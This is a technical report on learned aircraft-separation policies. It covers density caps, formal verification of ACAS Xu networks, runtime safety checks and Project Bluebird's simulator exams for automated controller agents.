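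B's network could slow B further once its input showed that A had not sped up, but a later correction has to be larger. The network would also need to have been trained with aircraft that fail to speed up. If A had always cooperated in training, the policy might keep choosing speeds for B that work only if A speeds up, until it was too late.

The available evidence is indirect. In the drone study by Sharifi and colleagues, a learned fleet performed best alongside a rule-based fleet, but it had trained with that fleet. In Li and colleagues' study, the learning aircraft flew among aircraft that never reacted, in both training and testing. The 2020 paper credits an earlier planning method with handling drones that do not cooperate, but its own tests include no such aircraft. A useful experiment would train a policy only with cooperative traffic, then test it with a growing share of aircraft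 that ignore it.

A forward checker can fairly easily handle an aircraft that ignores instructions but keeps to its flight plan, because the prediction is still right and the other aircraft can avoid it. An aircraft that leaves its plan without warning is hard for both methods to handle. If it also broadcasts nothing and no radar detects it, neither method can respond.

### Limiting traffic density

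The performance of learned policies often deteriorates quickly when traffic is denser than in training. When Badea and colleagues doubled the number of aircraft from ten to twenty, losses of separation per episode rose almost fourteenfold. One solution is to prevent traffic from becoming that dense.

In *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing*, Chen, Evans and colleagues combined a policy based on D2MAV-A with a scheduler for air taxis. The simulated network had three routes and two bottlenecks, where routes merged or crossed. The scheduler capped the number of aircraft that could pass each bottleneck in each 200-second window and held the rest on the ground. The policy then adjusted speeds in flight.

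The safety target was 0.94 mid-air collisions per 100,000 flight hours. The table gives the estimated rate under heavy demand with the learned policy, with a simple rule based on the distance to the aircraft ahead, and with no separation in flight.

| Aircraft allowed per 200 seconds | Learned policy | Simple rule | No separation in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 75.51 |
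| 7 | 0.66 | 115.34 | 122.14 |
| 8 | 3.70 | 242.24 | 112.65 |
| 10 | 23.49 | 623.08 | 163.31 |

The learned policy met the target with up to 7 aircraft per window, and the simple rule with up to 4. A cap of 7 instead of 4 cut the average ground delay in heavy demand from 505 seconds to 158. Without any cap, the policy barely reduced collisions in heavy demand, with an estimated 196 per 100,000 flight hours against 206 if nobody intervened.

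The policy had trained with a cap of 10, yet it missed the target even at its own training density. A safe limit therefore has to come from testing, not from the training traffic. The cap also made training possible. With a cap of 6 aircraft per window, the policy settled after about 30,000 episodes. With a cap of 8 it took up to 120,000, and with no cap it never learned to avoid near mid-air collisions.

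The collision rates depend heavily on the assumption that separate collision avoidance equipment would prevent 99.5% of collisions. Chen and colleagues counted near mid-air collisions, here approaches within 150 metres, multiplied them by the chance that one becomes a collision, and then multiplied the result by 0.005 to account for the equipment. Working backwards, the 0.66 for a cap of 7 corresponds to about one near mid-air collision every four flight hours. Without the equipment, the estimate would be 132 collisions per 100,000 hours, about 140 times the target. This system too meets a collision target while constantly breaking its wider separation distance, with aircraft coming within 500 metres of each other 46 to 63 times per flight hour, depending on demand.

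The principle would suit airliners, since planners already regulate their flow this way. A tested policy could come with a maximum density for each sector, which planners could enforce. But the policy's own speed changes alter when aircraft reach the next bottleneck, so traffic scheduled within the limit can still bunch up in flight. Chen and colleagues suggest that the scheduler should allow for this by treating arrival times as uncertain. Ground delays also cannot reduce density when a storm closes a neighbouring sector and diverts aircraft already in the air through this one.

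## Can a learned policy be given a safety guarantee?

There appears to be no published proof that a learned policy keeps a whole sector of airliners apart, and such a proof would be far harder than any that exists for two aircraft. A more practical design leaves the policy unproved and adds a runtime check, a separate component that tests each action before the aircraft carries it out and replaces the action if it is unsafe. The guarantee then comes from the check, and it holds only while the check's assumptions about aircraft behaviour are true.

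### Rates, properties and whole-system proofs

People use "guarantee" for three different claims. The table gives an example of each for the crossing pair, where aircraft A is 40 nautical miles from the crossing and aircraft B is 43 nautical miles from it.

| Claim | Example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | One pair of aircraft lost separation in 200 simulated episodes | Traffic, weather and faults in the simulator match real ones in kind and frequency |
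| Proof about the network | If B is 3 to 6 nautical miles further from the crossing than A at equal speed, the network never advises B to speed up | The inputs are correct, and the property matters for safety |
| Proof about the whole system | From every permitted starting position, A and B never come within 5 nautical miles | The model covers everything that the aircraft, their crews and other traffic might do |

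Brittain and Wei based their "safety guarantee" solely on a rate measured in a test too small to establish a very low rate. Larger measurements of this kind are important evidence in aviation. Sydney Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) report in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that simulations suggest TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about 8-fold if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both do and their crews respond.

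A proof about the network covers every input in a stated range, including inputs that no simulation produced, but it covers only one decision at a time. B's network could satisfy the rule in the table at every step, and B could still lose separation because the network never slowed it enough. A proof about the whole system has to cover the full loop, in which the network gives advice, the aircraft responds, the inputs change and the network gives advice again.

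### What a forward check guarantees

Forward integration also offers only a conditional guarantee. If the checker predicts that two aircraft will stay at least d apart, and neither is ever more than e from its predicted position, the real distance between them is at least d − 2e. Autoresolver tests its candidate trajectories against a separation of 7 nautical miles, so the 5-nautical-mile minimum holds if neither aircraft strays more than 1 nautical mile from its prediction.

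A steady ground-speed error of 11 knots uses up that mile in the 5.5 minutes before the crossing pair are closest. Pepper and colleagues' better model had a larger average airspeed error, although they measured it on descents.

Mathematicians can prove that the checking program is correct. In *Formal Verification of Conflict Detection Algorithms for Arbitrary Trajectories*, Narkawicz and Muñoz approximate curved paths with polynomials to verify conflict detection along them. Such a proof rules out missed conflicts between the paths the program receives, but the aircraft may fly different paths.

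### From a table to a network: ACAS X and ACAS Xu

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, is the closest precedent for a policy computed in advance. It works in the last minute or so before a possible collision. Its designers divide possible encounters into a finite set of states. In the version that advises climbs and descents, a state consists of the aircraft's relative altitude, each aircraft's vertical rate, the previous advisory and the time until they lose horizontal separation.

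A computer starts with the states in which that time is zero, assigns a large penalty to collisions, and works backwards. For each earlier state and each possible advisory, it averages the penalties of the states that could follow, weighted by their probability, and stores the result in a table. Smaller penalties for issuing or reversing an advisory discourage unnecessary alerts. In flight, ACAS X looks up the present state in the table and picks the advisory with the lowest penalty. If the sensors leave the state uncertain, it averages the penalties over several possible states.

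ACAS X, like the 2019 network, does its planning before the flight, but its calculation covers every state in the table, and an engineer can look up any entry.

ACAS Xu, the version for larger drones, also advises turns. An early table for these turn advisories took more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory in certified aircraft equipment. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until loss of vertical separation. However, the networks also produce answers for every input between the table's entries, and nobody has examined those answers.

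In *Reluplex*, Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed a solver that can examine these networks. Each network has 300 nodes of a type called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Once every node is fixed as "on" or "off", the network becomes a set of linear equations, which standard software can solve. However, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that n nodes can require solving 2ⁿ separate problems, which for 300 nodes is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex delays fixing the nodes for as long as possible, and tries the "on" and "off" cases separately only for nodes whose values repeatedly violate the ReLU rule. It searches for an input that violates the safety property, and if it can show that none exists, the property holds throughout the input range.

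One property concerns an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the ownship, with both aircraft at about 570 knots or more. Reluplex proved that none of the 42 networks tested would ever rank "clear of conflict" as the best advisory in that situation. The proofs took just under eight hours in total.

The proof of this property rules out an absurd answer, but it does not show that the networks prevent collisions. The aircraft are closing at more than 1,900 feet a second, so if they were at the same altitude they would meet in less than a second, too late for any turn to help. Reluplex also timed out on one property and found a counterexample to another, in which a network's output contradicted the original table.

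### From the network to the whole encounter

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) combined limits on a network's outputs with limits on how the aircraft could move to prove that some networks inspired by ACAS X were safe throughout an encounter. When they relaxed the limits on the aircraft's motion, some encounters became potentially unsafe.

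In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove the same for the 45 prototype networks. They made the task easy for the networks by assuming perfect sensors, an instant response to each advisory and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. They also rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before each query. The rounded system behaves like a large table, so checking it only requires running the networks.

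Bak and Tran started from every possible near mid-air collision, with the aircraft within 500 feet of each other horizontally. They worked backwards one second at a time, finding the earlier positions and advisories that could have led there. If they could trace a path back to a separation beyond 60,760 feet, the limit of the system's range, they had found an encounter that began safely and ended in a near mid-air collision.

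They usually found one in less than a minute, and the original networks failed in the same encounters without any rounding. In one case, the ownship was already moving clear of a faster intruder coming from behind when the network turned it back into the intruder's path.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet a second (about 590 to 710 knots). The proof took 32 minutes. They found a failure of the original networks at 964 feet a second.

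They also simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 failures. When the aircraft were also converging vertically, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained no failures of that kind. The networks came from an early prototype, so these failures do not apply to the ACAS X tables, but they show that a large simulation can miss a fault that a systematic search finds quickly.

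### Why many aircraft are harder to verify

Bak and Tran divided the possible near mid-air collisions into 1.27 million pieces. Adding a third aircraft anywhere within the system's range would multiply the number of pieces by about 130 million, because on the same grid that aircraft could be in about 46,000 positions, with 240 headings and 12 speed bands.

That third aircraft could still be one that never reacts, but if every aircraft decides for itself, the proof also has to account for all their decisions. With three speed advisories each, 30 aircraft have 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, possible combinations of advice every 12 seconds. The networks would produce far fewer from any particular state, but the proof has to establish which ones. It also has to cover many more steps than a collision avoidance encounter does, because speed changes take several minutes to work.

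Even if each of the 2019 network's 30 inputs were rounded to one of ten values, there would be 10³⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. Solvers such as Reluplex are also limited by network size. Guy Katz and colleagues could prove properties involving two copies of a network only when the networks were small, because two copies have twice as many nodes. A proof about a sector would need a copy for each aircraft. D2MAV-A's attention step multiplies inputs together and uses exponentials, which a solver built for linear equations and ReLUs cannot represent exactly.

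*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the 2017 verification method to convolutional networks, which are common in image processing. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) first converts a learned policy into a decision tree, a series of simple tests that is easier to analyse. The proof then applies to the tree, so it covers the aircraft only if they fly the tree's policy or the network is shown always to agree with it. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) proposes a decentralised approach for groups of robots. All three address part of the difficulty, but existing whole-system proofs still fall well short of covering a sector of airliners.

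### What NASA's geometric proofs cover

Proofs are much easier for a rule that people have written as a formula. Muñoz, Butler and colleagues (2010), in *A Criteria Standard for Conflict Resolution*, give a test for whether a proposed change of velocity resolves a conflict:

s · v′ ≥ εR det(s, v′), where R = √(|s|² − D²) / D

Here s is the ownship's position relative to the intruder, v′ is the ownship's proposed velocity relative to the intruder's current velocity, D is the horizontal separation minimum, and det(s, v′) = sₓv′ᵧ − sᵧv′ₓ. The value of ε is +1 or −1 and sets the side on which the aircraft pass each other.

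For B in the crossing example, s is (40, −43) and R is 11.7. If B holds 450 knots, the left side is −37,350 and the right side is about −15,800 with ε = +1, so the test fails. It also fails with ε = −1. If B slows to 400 knots, the left side becomes −35,200 and the right side about −39,200, so the test succeeds.

Muñoz and colleagues used PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify two main results. If one aircraft passes the test and the other holds its velocity, they stay separated. If both change velocity and pass the test with the same ε, they stay separated even if their new velocities come from different algorithms. The next table shows why the two aircraft must use the same ε.

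| Speed of A | Speed of B | Closest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 450 knots (unchanged) | 400 knots | 5.6 nautical miles |
| 350 knots | 450 knots (unchanged) | 5.2 nautical miles |
| 350 knots | 400 knots | 1.8 nautical miles |
| 500 knots | 400 knots | 8.6 nautical miles |

Slowing either A or B resolves the conflict, but slowing both does not. A's slowdown passes the test only with ε = −1, and B's only with ε = +1. If both have to use +1, A must speed up instead. Muñoz and colleagues give a formula with which both aircraft compute the same ε from their positions and velocities, without exchanging messages. Airlines could therefore fly different learned policies in one sector, provided each aircraft applied this test to its policy's advice.

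The proofs assume exact position data, exact arithmetic, instant manoeuvres and only two aircraft in conflict. Later NASA work relaxed some of these assumptions, but the two-aircraft assumption is a serious limit in a busy sector.

Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues, in *DAIDALUS*, describe similar algorithms that warn drone pilots about nearby traffic. The software shows which ranges of heading, speed and altitude would keep the drone well clear if the other aircraft flies straight. NASA notes that an American performance standard for drones includes it. NASA (2024) also lists properties that have been proved, including that an alert will not disappear and then reappear if neither aircraft manoeuvres. The proofs concern ideal real numbers and do not cover the rounding errors that an actual computer introduces, which Ferreira's dissertation examines.

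*Formal Verification of Distributed Aircraft Controllers*, by Loos, Renshaw and Platzer, proves separation for any number of aircraft. Each aircraft has a disc of airspace that no other may enter, and when two discs come too close, the aircraft start circling inside them. The proof then only has to show that the discs stay apart and that each aircraft stays inside its own.

In the version meant for airliners, the disc's radius is twice the aircraft's smallest turning radius, or about 10 nautical miles at 450 knots and a 30-degree bank. To keep 5 nautical miles between discs, two aircraft at the same level would have to start circling while still 25 nautical miles apart, which would waste far too much airspace en route. The proof also covers only flight at one level and constant speed, and it applies to a rule written by people.

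### Checking the policy's advice in flight

A runtime check avoids the need to prove anything about the network. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls runtime checking the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers. Its example is Auto GCAS, which takes over from a pilot when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. In this case the unverifiable component is the pilot, and the program that takes over contains no machine learning.

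For aircraft separation, the check could work like this:

1. Before the aircraft follows the policy's advice, the check predicts where the advice would take it by the next decision.
2. It looks for a backup manoeuvre that would still keep the aircraft clear from that point.
3. If there is one, it accepts the advice and stores the backup.
4. If there is none, the aircraft flies the backup stored at the previous step.

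An aircraft that starts with a backup will always have one, as long as the other traffic and the prediction errors stay within the check's assumed limits.

Suppose B's policy keeps advising it to hold 450 knots, and the backup is to slow down by up to 60 knots. If we ignore the time B takes to slow, this backup works as long as B starts it within the next 103 seconds and A holds its speed. The check therefore accepts "hold" eight times. A ninth "hold" would take B to 108 seconds, when the backup would no longer work, so the check overrides it and slows B down. A check that looked only 12 seconds ahead would have accepted "hold" for several more minutes, because the aircraft would not have lost separation by the next decision.

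Reachability analysis can compute these limits in advance. For every state of a pair of aircraft, it calculates the minimum distance there would be between them if the ownship made its best manoeuvre from then on. The states where that distance is at least 5 nautical miles form the safe set, and the check must keep the aircraft inside it.

A control barrier function turns the safe set into a quick test. It is a number h that is positive inside the set and zero at its edge, and the check accepts an action only if h does not shrink too fast:

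h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(present state)

Here γ is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to the discount factor in training. A small γ makes the check act early and gently, while a γ close to 1 lets the aircraft approach the edge quickly.

The choice of h must account for how slowly the aircraft respond, or the rule can require something B cannot do. Suppose an engineer sets h to the distance between A and B minus 5 nautical miles, and γ to 0.1 for each 12-second step. The rule permits any action until the aircraft are about 26 nautical miles apart. It then requires their closing speed to fall by about 64 knots in the next step, but B can reduce it by only about 8 knots by slowing one knot a second.

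*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes control barrier functions on the VISTA F-16, a crewed experimental jet. However, a fighter can manoeuvre far harder than an airliner, and protecting only one aircraft avoids the problem of several checks acting at once.

### When no safe action remains

Reachability analysis requires too much computation with more than a few aircraft. It takes five numbers to describe the relative position, relative heading and speeds of a pair. With 50 grid points for each number, there are about 300 million states. A third aircraft adds four more numbers and raises the total to about 2 × 10¹⁵. Engineers therefore often compute a safe set for each pair and require the ownship to stay inside all of them.

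*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* points out that this approach can fail because a state that is safe for every pair separately may not be safe for all of them together. Suppose that a third aircraft, C, follows B at 450 knots, 6 nautical miles behind. B could stay safely clear of either A or C alone, but no speed is safe for both. To stay clear of A, B must slow to about 408 knots, but C would then be only about 2 nautical miles behind B by the time B reached its closest point to A. Speeding up to pass ahead of A would take about 575 knots, almost the speed of sound at 34,000 feet.

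A turn or a climb might solve this, so a check that can use only speed advisories gives up some safety. C could also slow down, but B's check cannot rely on that unless the aircraft have coordinated this. The 2025 paper combines reachability-based barrier functions with a policy trained to avoid such traps before the check has to act. That should make traps rarer, but the avoidance is learned, and there is no proof that it always succeeds.

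ACAS X has the same problem with several intruders. It scores each advisory by the intruder for which that advisory works out worst, then picks the advisory with the best score. Sydney Katz and colleagues give an example with one intruder on each side at equal distances. Turning either way could be equally bad, so the logic advises no manoeuvre. It also gives no advice when a collision is so close that neither a climb nor a descent would prevent it.

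If an en-route check cannot preserve 5 nautical miles of separation, it can still choose the widest possible miss, as TSAFE does, and alert a controller. TCAS remains as the last layer of protection. But the guarantee of separation has already failed by then, so designers need to know how often this would happen.

Overrides can also clash. In the earlier table, A's check could slow A to 350 knots while B's check slowed B to 400, and the aircraft would pass 1.8 nautical miles apart, even though each check would be correct if the other aircraft held its speed. NASA's shared ε prevents this for two aircraft. TCAS and ACAS X use transponder addresses to make one aircraft the leader. The leader chooses first and sends the other aircraft a message such as "Do Not Climb", which rules out incompatible choices.

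An override may do little to improve safety, even without a clash. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* tested two ways of protecting a drone policy when satellite positioning was unreliable. Both methods estimated the worst case consistent with the data. Overriding unsafe actions with a one-step barrier function did not measurably improve safety. Feeding the worst-case estimate to the policy, without overriding its actions, cut near mid-air collisions by 90%.

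According to the paper, the policy had learned to resolve conflicts over several steps, and the override interrupted those manoeuvres. A check that looked several minutes ahead might do better. Correcting the inputs worked best, but it leaves the final decision to a network that has not been proved safe. Designers could use both methods, with the check overriding the network only when the last backup was about to expire.

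The policy could also be trained to imitate the safety filter that checks its actions. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) aims to make the filter unnecessary in this way. Without the filter, though, any guarantee would again have to come from a proof about the network.

### The system flown on a Cessna Caravan

If a policy issues one speed advisory at a time, the check has to rely on a guess about what the policy will advise next. Researchers at Boeing and the University of Illinois avoided this by having their policy produce a complete path. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* describes the system, which they demonstrated on a Cessna 208 Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, near Moses Lake in Washington State in 2021.

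*Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* describes a network whose inputs are the heading and speed of both aircraft, and the distance and direction of the intruder and of the point where the Caravan should rejoin its route. The network outputs a turn rate and an acceleration. A simple model moves both aircraft forward by one second, then the network runs again from their new positions. The program repeats this cycle, recording a waypoint every 20 steps. It produces the full path of 20 waypoints, covering 400 seconds, in less than 60 milliseconds.

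This is forward integration with a learned policy steering. It needs only one path because it tests no alternatives. The model was deliberately conservative, limiting turns to 3 degrees a second although the Caravan could manage 5, so that the aircraft could follow any turn in the path. Sending the network's commands straight to the flight controls had proved unreliable and caused oscillations.

In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the system avoided the intruder and returned to its route 98% of the time. In most failures, the aircraft had started too close together. Its developers concluded that it needed a safety layer, and designed it to work with a separate monitor. If the aircraft drifts too far from the planned path, the monitor can request a new path or switch to a backup mode.

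The flight is good evidence that a learned policy can work with a real autopilot. It is much weaker evidence about en route separation, because the system dealt with a single passive intruder and required a distance of only 1,000 metres.

### How much of the saving survives

A runtime check restores some of the forward integration that the 2019 proposal was meant to avoid. The check tests the path the ownship would fly if it received no further advice. The next table continues the earlier estimate for a sector of 30 aircraft, in which computing a realistic 20-minute path takes 120,000 operations and comparing it with the 29 others takes 7,000.

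| Where the computing happens | Search over 50 paths | Policy without a check | Policy with one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the ground, with the other aircraft's paths already computed | 6.3 million | 0.2 million | 0.33 million |
| On board, with the other aircraft's paths still to compute | 9.8 million | 0.2 million | 3.8 million |

When the policy runs on the ground, adding a check preserves most of the saving in computing. The policy needs about 1/19 of the computing that the search does with the check, and about 1/32 without it. On board, the check reduces the saving from about 50-fold to less than 3-fold, because the aircraft has to predict the paths of all the others before it can check its own. Aircraft could avoid this by broadcasting their planned paths, but they would then depend on that data being right.

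These figures assume that the check accepts the first proposal. If it rejected one proposal in ten and the full search then ran, the average on the ground would rise to almost a million operations, still less than a sixth of the number needed to search every time. The worst case would take slightly more operations than searching without the network. Designers of flight software have to allow for the worst case, so they would save on the processor only if they replaced the search with a simple fallback, such as a stored backup manoeuvre.

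Predicting how all the aircraft will respond to each other takes much more computation. To do for 30 aircraft what the Cessna system does for one, the program would have to query D2MAV-A for every aircraft at every 12-second step. Over 20 minutes, this would take 3,000 queries and about 600 million multiplications, almost a hundred times the computation needed for the search on the ground. The forecast would also be unreliable if the policies chose their actions at random or came from different suppliers.

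For the task in the 2019 tests, even a simple search may need less arithmetic than the network, and NASA's formula reduces the arithmetic for checking further. The formula takes about ten multiplications for each intruder, so testing one speed against 29 aircraft takes about 300, and testing 20 speeds takes about 6,000. A learned policy would then save no computation, so it would be worth using only if it chose better speeds than the search.

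## Would a controller accept the way these systems separate aircraft?

A controller would probably reject the way Brittain and Wei's policy separates aircraft, even when no aircraft lose separation. British instructors expect each instruction to leave the traffic safe if no other follows, but the policy relies on changing its advice every 12 seconds. The best evidence of what instructors accept comes from Project Bluebird, which put two programs through trainee controllers' simulator exams. Neither program was a learned policy, so the results show how demanding the standard is but not how well reinforcement learning would meet it.

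### The digital twin

Project Bluebird is a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It develops "agents", its term for programs that make control decisions, whether or not they learn. According to NATS's *Project Bluebird*, such agents could one day advise controllers.

The agents work in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of London's en-route airspace. Pepper and colleagues measured the trajectory errors of this same model, which draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. A user chooses which sectors an agent controls. Aircraft outside those sectors follow their recorded tracks until they enter one, when the twin begins to simulate them. A simulated pilot carries out the agent's instructions after a realistic delay. The agent receives a wind forecast but has no access to the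 actual wind that moves the aircraft. Controllers can watch on a display like the one they use at work, take over individual aircraft, or run a neighbouring sector themselves.

For the exams, the twin switches to Medway, the fictional sector that NATS uses at its training college. It also imitates the college's simulator instead of using its own model of how real flights vary, so the aircraft probably behaved more predictably than real ones.

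### The exam

New NATS trainees take a five-month basic course with about 30 practice exercises on a simulator, followed by exams. Carvell and colleagues spent a year adapting the course for software, with help from controllers and instructors. Developers could run their agents on the practice exercises as often as they liked, but the exam exercises were hidden from them, as they are from trainees.

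Each agent controlled three exercises of 30 minutes while an instructor watched and graded four competencies:

- **Safety:** keeping aircraft apart, and making sure that they will stay apart.
- **Controlling:** giving accurate and timely headings and levels that suit the aircraft's performance.
- **Planning:** spotting future conflicts and preparing for them.
- **Coordination:** delivering each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed level.

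The college also grades communication and human factors, such as a trainee's resilience after mistakes. Carvell and colleagues left these out, and the agents sent their instructions as data instead of speech.

For every exercise, the instructor gave each competency one of four grades, from "Not Achieved" to "Fully Achieved", and wrote a report. A separate assessor read the reports on all three exercises and judged each competency "Satisfactory" or "Unsatisfactory". A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. There is no fixed pass mark. A small, isolated error seldom leads to failure, but a repeated one may.

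Such grades depend on judgement, so Carvell and colleagues tested whether instructors agreed. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Kendall's W, a measure of how closely several rankings match, was 0.64. It equals 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages about 0.14 when seven instructors score at random. The instructors agreed far more than chance would explain, but two of them could still easily grade the same exercise differently. They scored agents as consistently as trainees, so the machines' unfamiliar style did not seem to confuse them. The study did not measure agreement on the assessor's final verdicts.

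### How Hawk and Falcon did

Hawk, one of the two agents, follows a decision tree that its developers built from expert interviews and training materials. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their routes and brings them to their cruising levels sooner. Falcon, the other agent, represents each aircraft's plan as a list of waypoints and levels, then uses an evolutionary search to adjust the plans until they are safe and efficient. Both took the exam in January 2025, and Hawk took it again in August after its developers revised the rules.

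| Agent and exam | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

In January, three of Hawk's aircraft missed their agreed exit levels, one by enough to involve two other sectors. In August, all of Hawk's aircraft left at the agreed level. Hawk had also begun to position aircraft early and to hold them at safe intermediate levels until the next level was clear. Falcon did well on coordination from the start because its search treats the exit level as a fixed requirement.

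In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview for CANSO, the trade body of air traffic control providers, Richard Cannon of NATS said that the developers of one agent had to limit how far ahead it planned so that it could respond in real time. As a result, it sometimes struggled with long-term planning and failed. Cannon did not name the agent, and he blamed a shortage of processing power that better code could ease. Still, this is a rare case where the computing needed to look ahead limited how well a system controlled traffic, and it gives some support to Brittain and Wei's complaint about forward integration.

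Safety remained unsatisfactory, although the assessor's comments record no loss of separation by either agent. Falcon had "multiple scenarios where safety was not ensured". Hawk failed to ensure separation six times and gave one unsafe instruction, issuing the necessary headings only afterwards. Carvell and colleagues do not say whether the comment on Hawk dates from January or August.

### Maintained and ensured separation

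Maintaining separation only requires that the aircraft never come too close, but the basic course teaches that ensuring separation also requires that they would have stayed apart without another instruction.

A controller might clear one aircraft to descend through the level of another, intending to turn it away in two minutes. If the turn comes in time, the aircraft never lose separation. But another pilot may be talking on the frequency when the controller needs to give the turn, or the crew may mishear the heading. An instructor would therefore mark the descent as an error even if the turn worked.

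A speed policy can make the same kind of error in smaller steps. In the crossing example, A and B pass 5.2 nautical miles apart if the policy slows B at four decisions in a row and then holds its speed. If the policy runs on the ground and the link to the aircraft fails partway through, B keeps the speed it has reached.

| Advisories to slow down that reach B | B's final speed | Closest distance |
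|---|---|---|
| None | 450 knots | 2.1 nautical miles |
| 1 | 438 knots | 2.9 nautical miles |
| 2 | 426 knots | 3.7 nautical miles |
| 3 | 414 knots | 4.4 nautical miles |
| 4 | 402 knots | 5.2 nautical miles |

The aircraft stay apart only if the policy keeps giving advice until the fourth step. A controller could get the same result with a single instruction to slow to 402 knots, which the crew would follow even if they heard nothing more.

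That instruction would still leave only 0.2 nautical miles to spare, and a ground speed 10 knots higher than expected would more than eliminate that margin. To pass 7 nautical miles behind A, the distance that Autoresolver requires, B would have to slow to about 372 knots, well below a normal cruising speed at 34,000 feet. A controller would more likely have B climb 1,000 feet in good time, which Brittain and Wei's network cannot advise. The climb would keep the aircraft separated even if wind changed their timing.

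Their design also leaves it unclear what B should do if the link fails after a single "slow down" advisory. The advisory sets the lowest cruise speed as a target, so B might keep slowing. B would then pass well behind A, but an aircraft following 6 nautical miles behind B at 450 knots would lose separation from it after about 85 seconds.

The 2019 reward does not discourage this because it depends only on the actual distances between aircraft. Two policies that produced the same tracks would score the same, even if one left the traffic safe at every step and the other only at the end. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* criticises a later system for the same reason, arguing that penalising only losses of separation allows decisions that controllers would judge extremely unsafe.

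Brittain and Wei never cut off the advice in their tests, so it is unknown how often a trained policy leaves aircraft in this position. Researchers could measure this by stopping the advice at a random moment in each episode and counting the losses of separation that follow.

### Rewarding ensured separation

Bluebird's own reinforcement learning agent, described in the action-stacking paper, uses a reward closer to the instructors' standard. One network controls two Boeing 757s at 30,000 feet. Every six seconds it can turn one of them by 10 degrees or do nothing. The safety part of its reward is:

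r = (d/150 − 1) · exp(−(p/5)²)

The present distance between the aircraft is d, and p is the closest distance predicted if they carry on, both in nautical miles. The formula applies while d is below 150. For the crossing pair, which start 58.7 nautical miles apart, the reward r is −0.51 when p is 2.1, −0.21 when p is 5.2 and −0.09 when p is 7. A wider margin therefore still gives a higher reward beyond 5 nautical miles.

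In 100 test episodes, the agent lost separation once. A version with 37 possible actions instead of five lost it nine times after similar training. One loss in 100 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.7%, which is high for only two aircraft. The test also counted only the distances that actually occurred, so the published result does not show how often the agent achieved ensured separation, even though the reward favours it.

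The agent also gave far too many instructions, averaging 81 in each half-hour episode, or one every 22 seconds. Its reward included a bonus for giving fewer than 30 per aircraft. At the same rate per aircraft, ten aircraft would need a radio message every four or five seconds. The average was about 7 when the agent only had to follow a route and didn't have to avoid the other aircraft.

Action stacking, the paper's main idea, could nevertheless help a speed policy. Before the simulation moves on, the program queries the network repeatedly and adds up identical actions, so seven turns of 10 degrees become one instruction to turn 70 degrees. Stacking could turn B's four advisories to slow down into a single instruction to fly at 402 knots. It works because training penalises frequent instructions, which teaches the network to issue them in bursts. Brittain and Wei's policy would need retraining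 with a similar penalty, and the Bluebird researchers have shown the method only for headings and levels.

Even a well-designed reward only makes ensured separation more likely, because the agent can trade separation against staying on the route and giving few instructions. This reward also relies on a single predicted distance. Training could account for variations in wind and pilot response by generating several possible futures and penalising the agent based on the worst one.

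Pepper and colleagues list reinforcement learning among the approaches used to build five mature agents with the twin, but the published exam grades cover only Hawk and Falcon. Outside researchers can now train policies in *BluebirdATC*, Project Bluebird's open-source version of the twin, which has environments for one or several learning agents. The exam exercises are confidential, but Carvell and colleagues plan to release an equivalent set.

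### Checking for ensured separation

A runtime check could enforce the standard more strictly than a reward. The check in the previous section accepts an action if a backup manoeuvre would still work afterwards. For ensured separation, the only acceptable backup is to make no further changes. The earlier check would let B hold 450 knots for eight decisions, but the stricter check would reject the first "hold" because the aircraft are already in conflict. It would also reject a single 12-second slowdown, which would not resolve the conflict on its own. The stricter check therefore has to test a complete instruction, such as a final speed, and action stacking is one way to supply it.

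Bluebird already has a rule-based agent that works on this principle. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, which plans for every aircraft in the sector and simulates the plan before issuing any instructions. It runs the simulation with different winds and pilot response times, and continues each run for 15 minutes with no further instructions, as if the radio had failed. If two aircraft come too close, Mallard changes the part of the plan responsible, using a ranked list of standard solutions, and simulates the whole sector again. If the plan is still unsafe after up to three successive changes, Mallard backs up and tries others. As a last resort, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a controller.

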